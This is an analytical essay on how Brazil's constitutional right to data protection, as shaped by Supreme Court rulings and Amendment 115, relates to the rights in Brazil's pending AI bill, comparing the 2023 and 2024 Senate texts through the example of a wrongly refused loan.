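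The conditions still allow useful sharing. Mendes approved of a 2022 rule that spares elderly and disabled people a trip to prove that they are still alive and entitled to their benefits. The social security agency can instead check, for example, whether they have recently renewed a passport.

### Informational separation of powers

Mendes's conditions resemble a principle that Sarlet and Sales Sarlet call the informational separation of powers. Under this principle, the state may not act as a single holder of information, so data that people give to one body for one purpose do not become available to all the others. They derive it from the separation of powers in Article 2 of the Constitution and argue that it already binds the state without an amendment. They quote the criminal law scholar Luís Greco, who reasons that if knowledge is power, a state with unlimited knowledge has unlimited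 power. Data Privacy Brasil published their study with a foreword by Bioni and Rafael Zanatta, who recommend it as a contribution to containing "techno-authoritarianism" in Brazil.

The justices had reached similar results before 2020. Justice Cármen Lúcia ruled that IBGE did not have to give federal prosecutors census data identifying 45 children in the city of Bauru who had no birth registration. Barroso blocked an order requiring the education statistics institute to hand over individual school records for an audit of Bolsa Família, the cash benefit for poor families. In both cases the second use was worthwhile, and registration might well have helped the children. But people had supplied the information for another purpose and under a promise of secrecy, and might be less willing to do so again if that promise were broken.

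The name is a loose analogy, because the classical doctrine divides power between legislature, executive and courts, whereas most of this sharing happens inside the executive. The ordinary rule that data should serve the purpose they were collected for already explains much of the result. The principle adds a concern with accumulated power, so a transfer can be objectionable even if no individual can show harm. Mendes did not use the phrase, and he let the unified register continue.

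### Whether the right binds companies

In the brief, Bioni and his co-authors describe due process as a limit on the state, so it is their least promising ground for duties on companies. It could still support such duties, because in 2005 the Supreme Court held that a composers' association could not expel a member without letting him defend himself. But the Court stressed the association's quasi-public role, which an ordinary shop or website does not have.

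Bioni and Monteiro note that people can also use habeas data, the remedy for seeing and correcting one's records, against private databases of public interest, such as those of data brokers. They add that the 2020 ruling binds private organisations, but this concerns the judgment's effect, and it does not follow that the right puts the same duties on a telephone company as on IBGE.

In his 2020 vote, which Hermes and Leal quote, Justice Mendes warned that companies with a great capacity to collect data control digital spaces. In 2022 he cited his own textbook for the view that fundamental rights oblige the state to protect people against private parties as well as public ones. But he added that the authorities can ordinarily choose how, which leaves most of the detail to Congress.

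The duties of public bodies and companies would differ in any case. A public body needs a public purpose and legal authority, whereas a company may use data to perform a contract and has its own economic freedoms. Customers can ask a company to transfer their data to a competitor, a right that Wimmer thinks would make no sense against a government database. The constitutional right probably binds companies too, but mostly through the LGPD.

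### How much the test leaves to judges

The Prosecutor General and ten justices assessed the same measure in 2020 and reached opposite conclusions. The Prosecutor General found it proportionate because the survey would inform the public and support health policy. Mendes saw the danger in this kind of reasoning. In 2022 he quoted two British researchers, Gillian Black and Leslie Stevens, who warn that if privacy counts only as an individual interest, public bodies will always find their own uses of data necessary and proportionate. Mendes therefore regards data protection as a collective interest as well, which gives it more weight, although judges must still balance it against other interests.

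The census measure and the driving licence transfer were easy cases because the state asked for nearly all the data with very little explanation. If IBGE had requested two million records, with a security plan and a working regulator in place, the justices could not have used Barroso's conditions to decide how much exposure of personal data to accept for a given gain in statistical precision.

It is easier to tell whether an agency has met its procedural duties. Anyone can check whether it has published its purpose, recorded its reasons and kept a log of access, without deciding how valuable its work is. This is probably the best practical argument for informational due process. But a judge must still decide when the safeguards are enough. Bioni called those in Provisional Measure 954 insufficient but did not say which of the missing ones would have made them sufficient.

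## From the constitutional right to obligations on AI systems

Bioni told the Supreme Court in 2020 that using data about people interferes with a fundamental right and therefore requires safeguards. He was talking about telephone customers, but the same reasoning could support duties for AI systems:

1. AI systems that judge people, for instance by scoring loan applicants, process personal data.
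2. Processing personal data interferes with a fundamental right.
3. Such an interference is lawful only with proportionate safeguards.
4. So whoever builds or uses these systems owes safeguards to the people they judge.

This argument is a reconstruction. The first step is a fact about how such software works, and Bioni supplied the second and third himself. But in his main public statements on Brazil's AI bill, he does not connect them or mention the 2020 ruling or Amendment 115.

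### Where Bioni makes the connection

Bioni had an obvious opportunity to invoke the constitutional right to data protection on 17 October 2023, when a Senate committee heard the jurists who had drafted the AI bill. Eduardo Gomes, the senator who had proposed Amendment 115, chaired the hearing. According to Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the jurist Fabricio da Mota Alves credited Gomes with the new right to data protection and said that AI regulation would help to protect it. Bioni spoke next and appealed only to rights in general, some of them essential to the "social contract". He and Rafael Zanatta had done the same in May in Data Privacy Brasil's response to the bill, *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill*, where they praise it for protecting fundamental rights without identifying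 which one their argument starts from.

Two other texts come closer. In their 2022 foreword to the study by Sarlet and Sales Sarlet, Bioni and Zanatta start from data protection as an autonomous right and warn against the unrestrained use of information technology. In *Key Themes in AI Regulation* (2023), which compares AI proposals in Brazil and abroad, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes connect automated decisions with informational due process. They explain it as a right to a fair hearing and a full defence, which should also curb undue interference with freedom, as in predictive policing.

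That passage fills a gap in the reconstruction. Justice Barroso's three conditions from 2020 were a clear purpose, minimal data and security. A bank could meet all three and still refuse a loan without giving a reason. Getting from the 2020 ruling to explanation and human review requires the part of due process that concerns hearings, which mattered little to the telephone customers in that case. Bioni and his co-authors supply that part in 2023, but they cite Bioni's earlier academic work for it, not the Court.

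He may have left out the constitutional argument because he did not need it. In 2020 he had to persuade judges that the Constitution barred the government's action, but Congress can regulate AI even if the Constitution does not require it. The bill also covers systems that use no personal data, and the right to data protection would have been a weak basis for regulating those.

### The commission of jurists

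In February 2022, the month Congress promulgated Amendment 115, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for the pending AI bills. The most advanced was Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies had approved in September 2021. It had 16 articles, mostly principles, and no list of rights. Bioni had criticised the Chamber for holding hearings on the bill without opening a public consultation.

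Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Over 240 days, the members heard more than 90 people and took written contributions from the public. In December 2022, they delivered a report of over 900 pages with a draft law of 45 articles. Pacheco filed the draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023.

The bill's language is closer to that of the 2020 case than the language Bioni uses in his speeches about the bill. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) lists data protection and informational self-determination among the law's foundations, and due process and proportionality among its principles. But the foundations also include free enterprise, innovation and the environment, so the list does not show that the drafters derived the bill from the right to data protection.

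### Risk levels and rights

Under risk-based regulation, duties grow with the danger that a system poses in its context of use. Rights-based regulation starts from what the people affected can demand. The two can conflict, because a regulator who weighs a system's likely harm against its benefits may decide to accept some wrongful refusals.

Bioni argues that riskier AI systems should carry heavier duties, while some rights apply at every level of risk. He told the senators that software for screening CVs calls for more care than a website chatbot, even if developers trained both in the same way, because the screening software can keep someone out of work. Zanatta and Bioni describe the bill's risk levels as a "calibration oriented toward fundamental rights".

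The 2023 text has three levels. It prohibits systems of excessive risk, such as those that use subliminal techniques to make people endanger their health. It lists 14 high-risk purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, welfare eligibility and criminal investigation, and the regulator can add to the list. All other systems are subject to lighter duties.

Bioni and colleagues suggest judging how seriously a proposal takes rights by what it prohibits outright. Pacheco's bill is only moderately strict by that test. The European Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, whereas the bill would let the police use it for listed purposes if a federal law allowed it and a judge had authorised it. The bill's ban on social scoring by the government applies only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate", so officials could argue that their scoring is legitimate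 and proportionate.

Bioni and his co-authors also care about who decides which risks are acceptable. They use the legal scholar Kaminski's four models of risk regulation, which range from numerical cost-benefit analysis to companies managing their own risks, and put most weight on the model in which the public scrutinises the decision. Brazil already does this in environmental law, where residents can speak at hearings on impact studies and civil society has seats on rule-making councils.

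### Algorithmic impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely effects on people and the measures taken to limit harm. Under the 2023 text, suppliers and operators of high-risk systems must carry one out, using qualified staff who can work independently. They must record the known and foreseeable risks, how likely and how serious the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and what they have done to address it. They must also keep the study up to date while the system is in use and publish its conclusions, subject to trade-secret protection.

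Bioni and his co-authors see this as a matter of procedural justice. People should be able to understand and influence a decision before a company or public body deploys the system, since a compliance check afterwards may come too late. They want assessments to be public and to involve the people affected, especially the most vulnerable.

The bill only partly does this. Under Article 25, those who update an assessment must consult interested parties. For the original assessment, Article 24 only allows the regulator to require participation. So the public may have no say until the system is running, when it is harder to change. Public bodies have stricter duties. They must hold a consultation and a hearing before they use a high-risk system, log who uses it and why, and stop using it if they cannot substantially reduce the risks.

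Bioni and his co-authors support the bill but call it "rather reactive". They want it to have a chapter that sets out a programme for public participation, with institutions to carry it out, as Brazil's internet and data protection laws have. They also object that the bill does not expressly include collective interests, such as work and the environment, in its impact assessments. At the hearing, Bioni added that the bill should set out in more detail how the future regulator would account for its own decisions.

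### What changed in the Senate

The Senate passed a revised text on 10 December 2024. It kept the main rights but changed the conditions for several of them.

| Right | 2023 text | Senate's 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| To know that one is dealing with an AI system | Any system | Any system |
| Not to suffer unlawful discrimination | Any system | Any system |
| To an explanation | Any system | High-risk systems |
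| To challenge the result | Results with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person | High-risk systems |
| To human review | The same results, unless review is provably impossible | High-risk systems, depending on context and the state of the technology |

Under the 2023 text, the right to challenge a decision depends on its effect on the person, while under the Senate's text it depends on how the law classifies the system. In most serious cases the outcome would be the same, since the high-risk list includes the most harmful uses. But the constitutional argument fits the 2023 version better. If the interference is with a person, someone who has suffered serious interference should not lose the safeguard because the software is missing from a list.

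The Senate also tasked the ANPD with coordinating supervision, whereas the 2023 text had let the government choose the regulator. This partly answers Bioni's 2020 question about who would supervise the safeguards.

The Chamber of Deputies has had the bill since then. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report and the two houses had not agreed on a text, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Their agreement matters because the bill would return to the Senate if the Chamber amended it. By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with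 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The AI bill was apparently still pending in early December, so none of its rights are yet in force. The technology bill whose passage Motta celebrated on 3 December concerns competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*).

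### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because a credit bureau has mixed up her debts with someone else's.

Under the Constitution alone, she has a general claim. She can use habeas data to see and correct the bureau's record, and she can argue that the bank has used inaccurate data about her without adequate safeguards. But item LXXIX does not mention explanations, deadlines or human review. She would have to persuade a judge to derive these requirements from it and apply them to a private bank.

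Article 20 of the LGPD is more useful. It lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests, expressly including those that define their credit profile. The bank must also give her clear information about its criteria and procedures. If it refuses on grounds of trade secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

The article has two large gaps. First, it covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so the bank could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Second, the reviewer need not be human. The 2018 law required review by a natural person, but a provisional measure removed the requirement that December. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. The bank could therefore have another program review the application, perhaps using the same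 incorrect debt records.

The 2023 bill would close both gaps. The bank would have to tell her in advance that it uses an automated system and what kinds of data go into it. After the refusal she could ask for a free explanation, which the bank would have to provide within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. The explanation would have to cover the data used, their source and the main factors in the decision, so she would probably discover the mistake. She could then have the data corrected and ask for a human review, whether or not an employee had been involved in the first decision. She could also challenge inferences drawn by statistically unreliable methods. Because credit scoring is on the high-risk list, Pacheco's text would make the supplier and the bank liable for damage without proof of fault.

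Her position under the Senate's text is less certain. Its high-risk list still includes access to essential services but appears to have dropped credit scoring as a separate entry. If a loan does not count as an essential service, she could not use the bill's rights to explanation, challenge and human review, and would again have to rely on Article 20.

An applicant for welfare would have more protection. Both versions treat eligibility for benefits as high risk, and the constitutional guarantee of due process binds a public agency directly. Under the 2023 text, the agency would also have had to hold a public hearing before using the system and have an official review the refusal on request.

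None of this entitles either applicant to the money, because a human reviewer can confirm the refusal if the data are correct and the criteria are lawful. The rights are most useful to people who were assessed incorrectly by the system.

### Systems without personal data and harms to groups

The first step of the argument holds for systems that judge individuals. A lender can train a model on anonymous records, but it has to enter an applicant's own data to score her. The step fails for much of the rest of the bill, which also covers software that controls the water supply or the electricity grid. Such software can injure thousands of people without processing any personal data.

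One could fairly reply that the argument only concerns systems that judge people, but then the right to data protection cannot justify the whole bill. For the water supply, the drafters have to rely on rights to life and health, or on ordinary consumer protection. Bioni's general appeal to fundamental rights covers these cases, but it gives less guidance on which duties follow.

Harm to groups is harder to address through individual data rights. At the 2023 hearing, Laura Schertel Mendes mentioned Amazon's recruitment software, which favored men because the company had mostly hired men before. A rejected woman might find every entry in her own file correct, because the bias only becomes visible when someone compares many applicants. Mendes also cited a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. The software may make more mistakes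 with Black faces, but the figure could also reflect where the police put the cameras and whom they look for. A person couldn't investigate either explanation with only a right to see her own data.

Data protection can partly cover such cases. Justice Gilmar Mendes treated it as a collective interest in 2022, and the bill would allow collective lawsuits. Equality is still the more natural basis. Bioni and his co-authors point out that the bill takes its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil. The bill's ban on discrimination would therefore have a constitutional basis even without Amendment 115.

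### Whether the LGPD is enough

A sceptic could accept all four steps and still see no need for an AI law, since the LGPD already contains safeguards. The refused loan shows that those safeguards are incomplete, but Congress could fix Article 20 with a two-sentence amendment that deletes "solely" and restores human review.

Some deputies prefer smaller changes of this kind. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee has approved Bill 6706/25, which would apply data protection rules to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. The second bill would change little for personal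 data, because the LGPD already applies regardless of the technology a company uses.

The better reason for a separate law is that the LGPD places its duties on those who process personal data. The bank processes applicants' data, but the firm that built and sold the scoring model may never see it, even though that firm chose the method and knows its weaknesses. The AI bill gives duties to suppliers as well as operators. It also requires a published assessment before anyone has been refused, whereas Article 20 helps people only after a refusal, and only if they complain. A repaired Article 20 would be enough for the woman with the mixed-up debts, but it would do little about a model that misjudges thousands of people who don't challenge the result.

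### The cost of a list of rights

Companies object mainly to the expense. Juliano Maranhão, another of the jurists, told the senators that supporters of the older Bill 21/2020 feared the new bill's detailed governance rules would delay investment. He runs an institute whose forum includes companies that use AI intensively. He noted that a large foundation model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The penalties add to the concern, since the 2023 text allows fines of up to 50 million reais per infringement, or 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue.

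Bioni does not think Brazil has to choose between regulation and innovation. He told the senators that innovation is a marathon, not a 100-metre sprint, and that people will stop trusting the technology if they have no guarantees. He also argued that principles need procedures, since a ban on discrimination is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the system reached its decision. He and his co-authors add that tying obligations to risk levels keeps the burden proportionate. The bill also lets the regulator set easier conditions for small firms and start-ups.

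This shows that regulation and innovation can go together, but regulation still costs money. Bioni gave the senators no figures for what the duties would cost or how much trust they would create. A company that spends money on explanations and assessments has less to spend on its product, and some useful systems may never reach the market.

The objection is strongest against the right to an explanation in the 2023 text, which has no threshold. Read literally, it would let someone demand a written explanation, within 15 days, of why a filter had put an email in the spam folder. The Senate removed that burden by limiting explanations to high-risk systems, but this limit is probably too narrow. It could have used the test the jurists had already written for challenges, which applies the right only when a decision has legal effects or a significant impact on the person. That test would exclude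 nearly all spam filtering but still cover the woman who was refused a loan, whether or not credit scoring was on the high-risk list.
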